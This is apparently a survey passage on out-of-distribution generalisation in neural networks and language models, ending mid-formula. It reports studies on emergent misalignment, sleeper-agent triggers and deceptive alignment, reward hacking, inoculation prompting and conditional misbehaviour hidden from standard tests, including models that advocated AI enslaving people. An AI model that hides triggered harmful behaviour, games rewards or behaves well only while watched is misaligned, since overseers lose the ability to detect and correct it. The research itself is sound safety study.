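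A recent experiment suggests that the order of the training examples can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times from identical weights. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that was best on the first collection was worst on the second. Because the initial weights were identical, the random seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When they retrained without dropout, most of the variation remained in the measures they checked, which were differences in error between groups of speakers. This points to data order, although they could not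 exclude small differences in the computer's arithmetic. Going through the data three times did not average the effect away, but a larger and more varied training set reduced it.

In the parcel example, the order of the training examples has no effect because they are all identical. In a deep network, an early example changes the gradients of later ones, so training on the same examples in a different order can lead to a different basin of the loss.

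Grammar offers a cleaner test, because researchers can write down both rules in advance. To turn "the dog that can swim has eaten" into a question, an English speaker moves "has", the auxiliary of the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which makes this question ungrammatical, but the two rules agree on sentences with only one auxiliary. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained language models on data that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. Accuracy on those sentences is 100% for a model that has learned the English rule and 0% for one that has learned the simpler rule. Training sentences with a clause nested in the middle made models more likely to learn the English rule, even though those sentences did not directly show which rule was correct.

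*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated such training with 80 seeds for each mix of data. Under several mixes, most models scored close to 0% or close to 100%, and few scored near the average. The results also varied with depth. When 90% of the data favoured the English rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models reached 100% and a few scored 0%. The choice of architecture can also remove the variation between seeds. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, where the data fit either a counting rule or a nested one, LSTMs (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) always learned the nested rule. The rule that transformers (the design behind today's language models) learned varied with the seed and the training settings.

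### Data that fit two algebraic groups

In mathematics, two rules can be exact and equally legitimate but agree on only some inputs. A group, for example, is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set, subject to a few axioms. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Another group can be defined on the same 120 elements with a rule that gives the same answer as the first for 55% of all pairs.

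Researchers trained 100 small networks on exactly those pairs, changing only the initial weights. About 90 of the networks learned the training pairs without following either rule on the rest. Four learned the first group's whole multiplication table and six learned the second's. Training used all the data at every step and involved no randomness, so the initial weights alone determined the outcome. Small random changes to the weights early in training could switch a network from one outcome to another. The outcome became stable later, though well before it was visible in the network's answers on the remaining pairs.

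A four-to-six split is too close to show a preference. A preference did appear among 10,000 networks with two smaller groups of 24 elements, where 6.5% learned one group, 0.5% learned the other and 93% learned neither. In a third pairing, only one group was commutative, meaning that the order in which two elements are combined never matters, and networks learned only that one.

The researchers also trained networks on a random sample of one group's full table until they had learned it, then continued with only the pairs on which both groups agree. About 7% of the networks lost part of the rule while remaining perfect on those pairs. Starting with the right rule did not guarantee keeping it, much as the weights (2, 3) drifted under the penalty.

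### Narrow finetuning with broad effects

Finetuning a language model on one narrow kind of prompt can change its behaviour on others in ways few people would have guessed from the data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. About 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were then misaligned, for instance recommending violence or arguing that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

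As a control, Betley, Warncke and colleagues finetuned a model on the same insecure code, but the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. This did not produce the broad effect. The finetuning outputs were identical, so the difference came from what those outputs implied about the assistant. They also found the effect in a model that had only been pretrained, which rules out later safety training as its sole cause. The effect was stronger when a question's format resembled the finetuning data.

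The same thing can happen with harmless data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant names bird species, always using 19th-century names that have since died out. In other conversations, the model then behaved as though it were the 19th century. It said there were 38 US states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

They explain this by comparing three policies. A modern assistant would almost never produce a long run of archaic bird names, so the data count heavily against the first policy, which leaves the model as it was. The second is a 19th-century persona, in the loose sense of a set of behaviours that all assume the period. The third behaves like the second when asked about birds and like the first otherwise. The second and third make the data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule

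$$\frac{P(\text{19th century everywhere}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{19th century for birds only}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{19th century everywhere})}{P(\text{19th century for birds only})}.$$

When two policies fit the training data equally well, the data cannot favour either one, so the prior decides between them. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that much of this prior comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1 was pretrained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably on none by a person who sounds Victorian only when discussing birds. They offer this explanation after the fact and do not claim that it would have predicted the result.

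Experiments on models' internal activity suggest that behaviour after finetuning depends partly on what was in the model before. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before finetuning on bad data. Removing activity along those directions throughout finetuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model, without finetuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity on each question before finetuning to predict how misalignment would vary between questions. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variance, which leaves at least half to the finetuning data and other causes.

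Like pretraining, an earlier round of finetuning can affect how a model behaves on inputs the objective does not cover. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) finetuned a model first on one task with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), then on another task under a particular system prompt. The first round caused what the model learned in the second to spread to more contexts.

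The usual training settings seem to have less influence on how far a behaviour spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how often finetuned models showed a behaviour inside and outside the training domain. After a standard rescaling of the rates, the points for Qwen and Llama models fell close to the same line. Changing the step size, the weight penalty or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Finetuning only the later layers changed the slope, so that unsafe behaviour remained strong in the training domain but spread less beyond it. Zhang and colleagues also tried various step-size schedules and found none that clearly reduced misalignment elsewhere while fitting the narrow data equally well.

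Researchers dispute how robust these effects are. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier reports that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment largely failed to hold up once the paper controlled for reply length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. The effects of some finetuning hardly spread at all. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on conversations that expressed political opinions affected a model's behaviour on a later task, but training on documents that presented facts about topics such as factory farming changed its answers to direct questions and little else.

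### Do networks prefer the simplest policy that fits?

Which policy is simplest depends on how simplicity is measured, so the popular claim that networks learn the simplest policy consistent with their data predicts nothing without a measure. In the parcel example, the weights (2.5, 2.5) have the smallest sum of squares, while (5, 0) and (0, 5) tie for the fewest non-zero weights and price a standard parcel at £5 and £0 respectively. The true rule is not the simplest under either measure. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists several other measures that researchers have used, such as how straight the boundary between two classes is, and adds one based on how rapidly the output varies with the input.

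The best evidence for the claim concerns networks with random weights. Many settings of the weights produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that several groups have found the same pattern, in which the probability of random weights producing a given function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, measured by the length of a compressed description. This bias towards simple functions exists before training, but it is weaker when the random weights are set up so that the network behaves chaotically, and such networks generalise worse.

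Whether gradient descent adds a bias of its own seems to depend on the amount of data. Researchers can test for this bias by drawing random weights until a network fits the training set, then comparing that network with a trained one. Gradient descent did better in earlier experiments with up to 32 examples, but had little or no advantage in others with much more data. Pakman and colleagues studied the range in between, using small image classifiers and 30, 300 or 600 examples, and found that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data grew. These comparisons measured accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images, so they provide little evidence about which policy a network learns when two policies differ only on inputs of another kind.

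*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts more specifically that a network learns the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the corrections needed to recover the training data. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and its mistakes take an average of 0.1 bits per example to correct, while the correct rule takes 110 bits and makes no mistakes. With $n$ examples, the shortcut needs $10+0.1n$ bits in total, so the theory predicts that the network will learn the shortcut when $n$ is below 1,000 and the correct rule when $n$ is above 1,000. Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features in the order that this kind of calculation predicts. More data can also do harm, when the corrections saved by a complicated but unreliable cue come to outweigh its longer description. If a shortcut makes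 no mistakes on any training input, as when every parcel goes by express, no amount of data will make the correct rule's total shorter than the shortcut's.

The differences between seeds count against the claim that networks always learn the simplest rule that fits, because six-layer models trained on the same sentences would then not divide between 0% and 100%. The differences are compatible with a weaker claim, that networks are only more likely to learn simpler rules, and the experiments on groups give this some support. Networks that learned the more popular of the two smaller groups tended to have smaller weights and to score as simpler on a measure of how many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. But many networks that learned neither group also scored as simple, and the researchers found no measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which one networks would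 learn.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to inferring good generalisation from simplicity. Classical learning theory has a theorem linking the two, but it concerns the simplicity of the whole class of models that a method can return. If that class is small enough, performance on the training sample is a reliable guide to performance on new data. Recent accounts of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of the individual network that training returns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects that to generalisation. The classical theorem also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it would not cover an input with zero probability under that distribution.

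For language models, a measure of simplicity has to take account of pretraining. GPT-4.1, trained on old names for birds, adopted the outlook of a whole century, although learning only the names sounds simpler. Betley, Cocola and colleagues point to related work on harmful medical advice, in which a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger weight changes to reach the same training performance as one that misbehaved generally. They have not made this comparison for the bird names. It would also be of limited use for prediction, because someone would first have to think of both policies and train a model to follow each.

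## Does more training on ordinary inputs change behaviour on other inputs?

An assistant might give good replies to prompts tagged "2025" and harmful replies to prompts tagged "2026". Its developer might suspect the fault but have only 2025 prompts to train on. The assistant already answers those well, and the training objective would not penalise the harmful replies to 2026 prompts. More training might still change those replies, because the same parameters produce both sets of replies.

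Researchers care about this question partly because of deceptive alignment, a hypothetical situation in which a model behaves well during training to keep its goals from being changed, and pursues them afterwards. Such a model would be less worrying if ordinary training removed hidden behaviour as a side effect. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that language models trained to behave harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training.

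### Training that suits two policies equally

Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026) ran many small experiments on this question in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*. Each experiment has a set of training prompts, a different set of evaluation prompts, and two behaviours that agree on the training prompts but not on the evaluation prompts. The model starts with the "initial" behaviour and is trained only on the training prompts. It then either keeps that behaviour on the evaluation prompts or switches to the "alternate" one. They call this "behaviour-compatible training", because it is compatible with both behaviours, and they call a switch "transfer".

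In one experiment, each prompt asked a large version of Qwen to respond according to the prompt's metadata, a language tag. The tag said English on every training prompt and Spanish on every evaluation prompt. Before training, the model followed the tag whether it said English or Spanish. After training on English replies written by another model, it answered in English even when the tag said Spanish.

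In another experiment, the training prompts asked for correct answers to school mathematics problems, while the evaluation prompts told the model to play a careless student and make at least one arithmetic mistake. After training, the model solved the evaluation problems correctly despite this instruction. In both experiments, the model had already shown the right behaviour on at least 95% of training prompts, and this rate did not rise during training, so the change did not come from correcting failures on those prompts.

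Xu, Westover and colleagues compared four training methods:

- Off-policy finetuning trains the model to imitate replies from a different model.
- Self-distillation trains it to imitate replies that it wrote itself before training began.
- The remaining two are forms of reinforcement learning with different reward functions.

A switch counted as transfer only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This threshold was meant to exclude models that ignored a language tag because training had broken them.

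All four methods caused transfer in some settings, and off-policy finetuning caused it most often. The settings were not a random sample, so the exact rates mean little. Before training, both the model and its teacher followed the evaluation instructions rather than showing the alternate behaviour, so the model cannot simply have copied that behaviour from its teacher.

The researchers expected unrelated instruction-following examples to prevent transfer, since these reward the model for following the prompt's instructions. Using such examples for 90% of the training data had little effect. Most runs took more steps to reach transfer, but fewer than ten times as many. Since the original training prompts were now only 10% of the data, these runs needed fewer of them than before.

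The alternate behaviour is sometimes worse. In one setting, the training prompts are harmless questions and the evaluation prompts are harmful ones that the model initially refuses, so transfer would mean that it stopped refusing them.

### Constant flags and varied instructions

The clearest pattern involved flags, which are values in the prompt that determine which of two instructions applies. One prompt contained an instruction to write like a 7-year-old if the year was 2025 and like an academic otherwise, followed by the year. The year was 2025 in every training prompt, and after training the model also wrote like a 7-year-old when the prompt gave 2026. The same thing happened in almost all the flag settings, regardless of how the flag was worded.

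To check that the flag was responsible, Xu, Westover and colleagues removed it from some settings and gave the instruction directly. For example, in the flag version of a poetry task, they told the model to refuse if a number was below 0.9 and to write a haiku otherwise. In the direct version, during training they told it to refuse, and during evaluation they asked it to write the haiku. Both versions involve the same behaviours, but transfer was much less common in the direct versions.

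Varying the instruction during training also made transfer less likely. A model trained with tags chosen at random from English, French and German still answered in Spanish when the tag said Spanish. A model trained with the tags English, British English and Scottish English answered in some form of English whatever the tag said. Both sets had three tags, so the effect seems to depend on how much the replies differ.

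Xu, Westover and colleagues informally suggest that a policy learns to use the tag only when correct replies require it. If every prompt asks for English, the policy can reply correctly without using the tag. If the prompts ask for three different languages, the policy must use the tag, and it can then handle a fourth language in the same way. They have not identified a mechanism that would explain this.

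Regularisation could explain why the models lose the ability to follow a tag, much as a penalty on the weights changed the predicted price of a standard parcel when every parcel in the data went by express. But the models kept most of their other unused abilities, and regularisation alone doesn't explain why this one should fade first. Alternatively, ignoring the tag may help a model imitate its teacher more closely, but this cannot explain transfer in self-distillation, where the model begins by imitating itself.

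Small changes to a setting could reverse the result. When the researchers swapped the two languages, training the model on Spanish tags and then giving it English ones, it followed the English tag. Qwen has probably seen much more English than Spanish, but they find this explanation unsatisfying because they thought of it afterwards. Training a model to mention plants made it mention plants even when the prompt asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not stop it mentioning cats when asked. The choice of teacher also affected the results. The researchers doubt that any short theory would predict all of them.

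Within the Qwen family, Xu, Westover and colleagues found that transfer was less likely in smaller models. They had expected the opposite, because *Sleeper Agents* had reported that triggered behaviour was more persistent in larger models. They are not fully confident in this trend, because the effect of the learning rate (the size of each training step) may depend on model size. Still, it is evidence against assuming that off-distribution behaviour is harder to change in larger models.

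### Had training simply damaged the models?

Commenting on the post, nostalgebrist proposed a less interesting explanation, that finetuning a model after reinforcement learning may make it worse at following instructions generally, including the Spanish tag. nostalgebrist cited an experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, in which even finetuning Qwen3-32B on its own outputs lowered its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Those outputs were generated before finetuning, so they matched the model less and less as training changed it. On this view, the unrelated instruction-following examples would not help much either, because other models wrote them.

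Xu, Westover and colleagues replied that they would not expect this at their lower learning rate, where transfer was still common, but agreed that some runs at high learning rates had done more damage than they would like. They then tightened the definition of transfer to also require that a model keep more than 90% of its original performance on Olympiads, a set of hard reasoning problems, and on FollowBench, another test of instruction-following. Self-distillation looked more effective under the stricter definition because it damaged the models less, and their other main conclusions stayed the same.

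The stricter test makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the remaining cases. General damage also wouldn't explain why a model trained on three languages still follows a fourth tag, or why the result changes when English and Spanish swap places. Training could still weaken instruction-following only for the kind of instruction that never varied, but this narrower objection is close to what Xu, Westover and colleagues mean by transfer.

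*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a follow-up, reports that several models became much worse at long mathematical problems after finetuning on another model's chat replies, but mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. The original MMLU condition could therefore miss a real loss of ability, though usually not a loss in instruction following. The follow-up attributes the loss to the models copying an unfamiliar style of reasoning that they use badly. A little training on ordinary chat replies that the models wrote before the finetuning usually restored most of the performance, so the ability was still there.

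The follow-up also trained models on an even mixture of two kinds of data, each labelled with a mode tag in the system prompt. The models lost mathematical ability in mode B, which was paired with the other model's replies, but kept it in mode A. A model can therefore confine a change to one tag when its training data pair the two tags with different replies.

### Selecting among conditional policies

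Barzdukas and colleagues offer a theory of when training on one kind of input will make behaviour worse on another. They treat a language model as a mixture of conditional policies, each of which behaves differently on recognisably different kinds of prompt. If $\pi_i$ is one of these policies and $w_i$ is its weight, the whole model is

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x).$$

The weights are the softmax of adjustable numbers $\eta_i$, so $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\eta_j}$ over all the policies.

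In their idealised version, reinforcement learning changes only the numbers $\eta_i$ and leaves the policies themselves fixed. Write $r_i$ for the expected reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts, and $\bar R=\sum_i w_i r_i$ for the average over the mixture. If training follows the gradient of $\bar R$ in very small steps, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

A policy's $\eta_i$ rises when the policy receives more reward than average and falls when it receives less. The equation has no term for the policy's behaviour on prompts outside the training distribution.

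Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results about this process, assuming that the policies do not all earn the same reward. The first, concentration, is that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward goes to zero. The second, amplification, is that if two policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps growing.

The proof is easier to follow in terms of $v_i=e^{-\eta_i}$, which is large for a policy with little weight. The equation above then gives

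$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\frac{r_i-\bar R}{Z},\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(v_j-v_i)=\frac{r_i-r_j}{Z}.$$

Suppose policy $i$ has the highest reward and policy $j$ a lower one. The proof shows that the difference $v_j-v_i$ then grows without limit. Since $v_i$ never rises, $v_j$ must go to infinity, and the ratio $w_j/w_i=v_i/v_j$ goes to zero, which is concentration. If both policies have the highest reward, the difference $v_j-v_i$ is a constant $c$, while $v_i$ falls for as long as worse policies remain in the mixture. When $i$ has the larger weight, $c$ is positive, so $w_i/w_j=1+c/v_i$ increases, which is amplification.

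For example, suppose two equally good policies start with weights of 40% and 20%, and a worse policy starts with the other 40%. When the worse policy has fallen to about 1.5%, the good ones have about 86% and 12.5%. The ratio between them has risen from two to nearly seven, although both earned the same reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the tied policies eventually divide the weight, but the first equation determines this for the idealised model. The rates of change of the $\eta_i$ add up to zero, so their sum is constant. As the $\eta_i$ of the worse policies fall without limit, the $\eta_i$ of at least one of the best policies must rise without limit. The best policy with the largest initial weight therefore ends up with all the weight, unless another started with the same weight.

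Policies that earn the same reward on training prompts may behave very differently on other prompts. Training can then shift behaviour on those other prompts towards whichever of these policies had more weight at the start, even though it earns no more reward than the others. If every policy in the mixture earns the same reward, training doesn't change their weights.

### Alice and Bob

To test the idea on a real network, Barzdukas and colleagues scripted two characters, Alice and Bob, who answer multiple-choice science questions. Each question carries the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions are the same under both labels. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Both begin every reply with their name.

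The researchers finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on 1,500 replies, half from the character Alice and half from Bob. Afterwards it replied as each character about half the time, whichever label it received. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name.

The model soon replied as Alice almost every time. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 that Gemma scored before any finetuning, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the model was trained on label B instead, it replied as Bob, and accuracy under label A fell to 0. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model could still answer them, but training had selected a character who refuses to.

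These accuracies come from always taking the model's most probable reply, which exaggerates small differences between the characters' weights. In preliminary runs that sampled replies at random, accuracy under label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as would be expected if Alice's share rose from a half to one.

The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. In another version, the characters had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on the second character's questions made the model reason in Chinese on those questions. On the first character's questions, it sometimes switched back to English and occasionally answered correctly. The selection was less complete than with named characters.

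A larger experiment used six labels and twenty characters, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer. The researchers then trained the model on labels A, D and F. The only character who answers all three became dominant, and accuracy rose to about 60% on A, D and F and fell to zero on B, C and E. The other nineteen characters answer at most two of the training labels and can earn at most about two-thirds as much reward, so the theory predicts that they will all disappear.

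The experiment with year tags tests whether a developer could keep a model's behaviour up to date by regularly training it on recent prompts from actual use. The characters with cut-offs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial data, and the model at first replied mostly as the 2024 character. Training on 2025 questions raised the 2025 character's share of replies to 81%, and training on 2026 questions then raised the 2026 character's share to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero through both rounds.

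The 2025 and 2026 characters earn the same reward on 2025 questions, so the result of the first update depended on their starting weights. The 2025 character's 81% is only weak evidence of amplification, because removing the 2024 character and keeping the original three-to-one ratio between the other two would have given the 2025 character 75%.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, training on one kind of prompt could change behaviour on another, but the studies differ in which policy the model followed on the other prompts. In one study, a model trained on 2025 prompts treated 2026 as though it were 2025. In the other, a model trained on 2025 questions kept refusing 2027 questions. Alice's refusals under label B resulted from training on label A, just as the English replies to Spanish tags resulted from training on English tags.

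One reason is that the reward distinguished between the policies in only one of the studies. Bob refuses label A questions, so the reward for those questions favoured other policies over Bob. In behaviour-compatible training, the initial and alternate behaviours both do well on the training prompts. In Barzdukas and colleagues' idealised model, a mixture of policies that all earn the same reward does not change, so the model cannot explain the transfer that Xu, Westover and colleagues found. That transfer must involve changes to the policies themselves, or something in the training other than the reward.

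The available policies also differed. None of the year characters answers 2027 questions, so selecting among them could never produce a model that does, but Qwen can easily answer in English whatever the tag. A useful test would add a fourth character who answers questions whatever the year. This character would tie with the 2025 and 2026 characters during training on 2025 questions, and under the theory, the one with the largest starting weight would win.

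The earlier training may also matter. Barzdukas and colleagues first finetuned their model on thousands of examples that paired different labels with different replies, which taught it to treat the label as important. In later attempts to reproduce the *Sleeper Agents* result, whether further training removed the triggered behaviour depended on the model, on the optimiser used to install the behaviour, and on whether the examples used to install it contained written reasoning.

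Neither study used a model that had developed its hidden behaviour naturally. Xu, Westover and colleagues mostly asked for the initial behaviour in the prompt, and Barzdukas and colleagues wrote it into the finetuning data. A deceptively aligned model might use many cues at once to distinguish training from deployment, none as easy to overwrite as a single tag. Xu, Westover and colleagues advise trying paraphrases when a test marks training and deployment by changing a few words, since transfer may be unusually easy in such a test.

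### When a cue is the same in every training example

A cue that never changes can also have the opposite effect, where the model shows what it has learned only when the cue is present. Researchers call this conditionalisation. Suppose every example in a finetuning set has the system prompt "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise" and a reply that gives bad medical advice. A later test without that prompt may find little misbehaviour, and an experimenter might conclude that the training failed to teach it, when the model may have learned to misbehave only when the prompt is present.

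This is a confound for experiments on transfer, because the effect of changing the prompts between training and testing can be mistaken for the effect of the method being tested. Researchers checked for it in seven experimental set-ups with small models. In most of them, training with irrelevant prompts like the one about Venus suppressed some of the learned behaviour in tests without those prompts. Even training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" reduced emergent misalignment. But when the data taught a model to reply in Spanish and in capitals, irrelevant prompts made these habits spread more widely. Each data point came from a single training run, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

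The confound is especially serious for inoculation prompting, which deliberately uses different prompts in training and in use. During finetuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it afterwards. For example, a model might be trained on insecure code with an instruction to act maliciously. The developer hopes that training won't make the model malicious in general, because the instruction already accounts for the insecure code.

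The same set-ups provide some evidence that inoculation does more than tie all the learned behaviour to a prompt. When it works well, it usually suppresses the unwanted behaviour more than the wanted one, though it often suppressed both. In one case, a model learned to reply playfully in French, with an instruction to be playful as the inoculation. Without that instruction, it used less French and was less playful. When the researchers used thousands of different wordings of the instruction, most of the French returned. Varying the wording also increased the unwanted behaviour in most set-ups, so some of the apparent benefit of a fixed inoculation prompt came from the fixed wording.

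Results are also confounded when the inoculation prompt fully describes the behaviour in the data. A model that already gives bad medical advice when prompted to do so has little left to learn from examples of it. If the model shows no misbehaviour in later tests, that may only be because training barely changed it.

Results from reinforcement learning also depend on the wording of the training prompt. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems where it could reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. When the training prompt told the model to reward hack without saying how, the model hacked about half the time in later tests without that prompt. When the training prompt described the particular hack, the rate in those tests was about zero.

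The flag effect can make inoculation fail completely. Xu, Westover and colleagues finetuned a smaller Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, and an ordinary inoculation prompt substantially reduced the hacking afterwards. They then rewrote the prompt as a flag, where 0 meant the model should hack and 1 meant it should do what the user intended. The flag was always 0 in training. When they set it to 1 in testing, the model hacked at least as much as it would have without inoculation. Inoculation worked again when they rephrased the test prompt, so the model had learned to hack on prompts with that form, whatever the flag's value.

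### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could respond to the form of a prompt in a similar way. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the finetuned model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in a distinctive format from the training data. With inoculation, most of the models never or almost never did so without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, they did so nearly every time.

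Prompts with the opposite meaning could also bring the behaviour back. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters produced substantial rates of Hitler replies. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate was zero for some training runs and 90% for others. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very close to the original. The first prompt may therefore have been an unusually bad choice.

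In the same paper, Dubiński and colleagues tested more training on good data, which is probably the first remedy a developer would try. They finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful replies. Misaligned answers to standard questions almost disappeared. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original model gave no misaligned answers with or without the prompt.

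A rate of 0.41% is low, and most of the effect came from two of the eight questions. The later training transferred well, though not completely, to code-like prompts that it never included. Mixing the good and bad examples worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions under the Python prompt. Its rate on the standard test was below 0.4% at both 20% and 90% insecure code.

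Conditionalisation could explain this difference. In a mixture, code-like prompts always come with bad replies and ordinary prompts with good ones, so a policy that separates the two fits the data better than one that behaves the same way everywhere. When the model is later trained on good data alone, it is not rewarded for keeping the distinction. Conditionalisation also appeared when all the training data had the same format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but when one question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

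Training a model on replies it wrote itself can reduce these effects. Dubiński and colleagues had models write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then finetuned them on those answers with the same prompt. If a model already gives such answers under that prompt, training on them should change it less. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer had any visible effect. The method also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

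## Can unseen behaviour be predicted from the goals and beliefs a policy seems to have?

The finetuning results were hard to predict, because changing a tag, a teacher or a few words of a prompt could reverse them. People often predict one another by inferring goals and beliefs. Someone who packs an umbrella on a dry morning presumably expects rain and wants to stay dry, and a friend who knows this can guess what they will do in a city neither has visited. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this method works for other systems too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps to predict how bears will act as the climate changes, whether or not they actually hold that belief.

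Applied to a trained policy, the method needs a goal and a world model. The goal is a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes, and the world model $\widehat M$ gives the probability of each outcome after each possible action. The predicted action on an input $x$ is then

$$a^*(x)=\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}\bigl[U\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(a)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent takes action $a$. The formula gives an answer for every input, including those outside the support of the training distribution. If a policy followed it everywhere, an observer who worked out $U$ and $\widehat M$ from common inputs would also know what the policy does on all the others.

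### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The best-known evidence that inferring goals this way can mislead comes from CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

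Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about very bad outcomes.

The failure is easy to miss if you look only at how often the agent collects the coin, because many coins lie on the way to the right-hand end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent.

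Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. To find this fix, someone has to suspect that the coin's position matters, or use a method such as minimax regret, which searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

Sometimes it isn't obvious which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both "find lines" and "find yellow things" fit the training rewards perfectly, so whether either goal is a mistake depends only on what the designer intended.

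Language models can fail in a similar way. The DeepMind paper *Goal Misgeneralization* gave the model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before working out a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?"

These descriptions use the word "goal" loosely, and a loose definition would make it empty, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. One can simply assign a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a new level:

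$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

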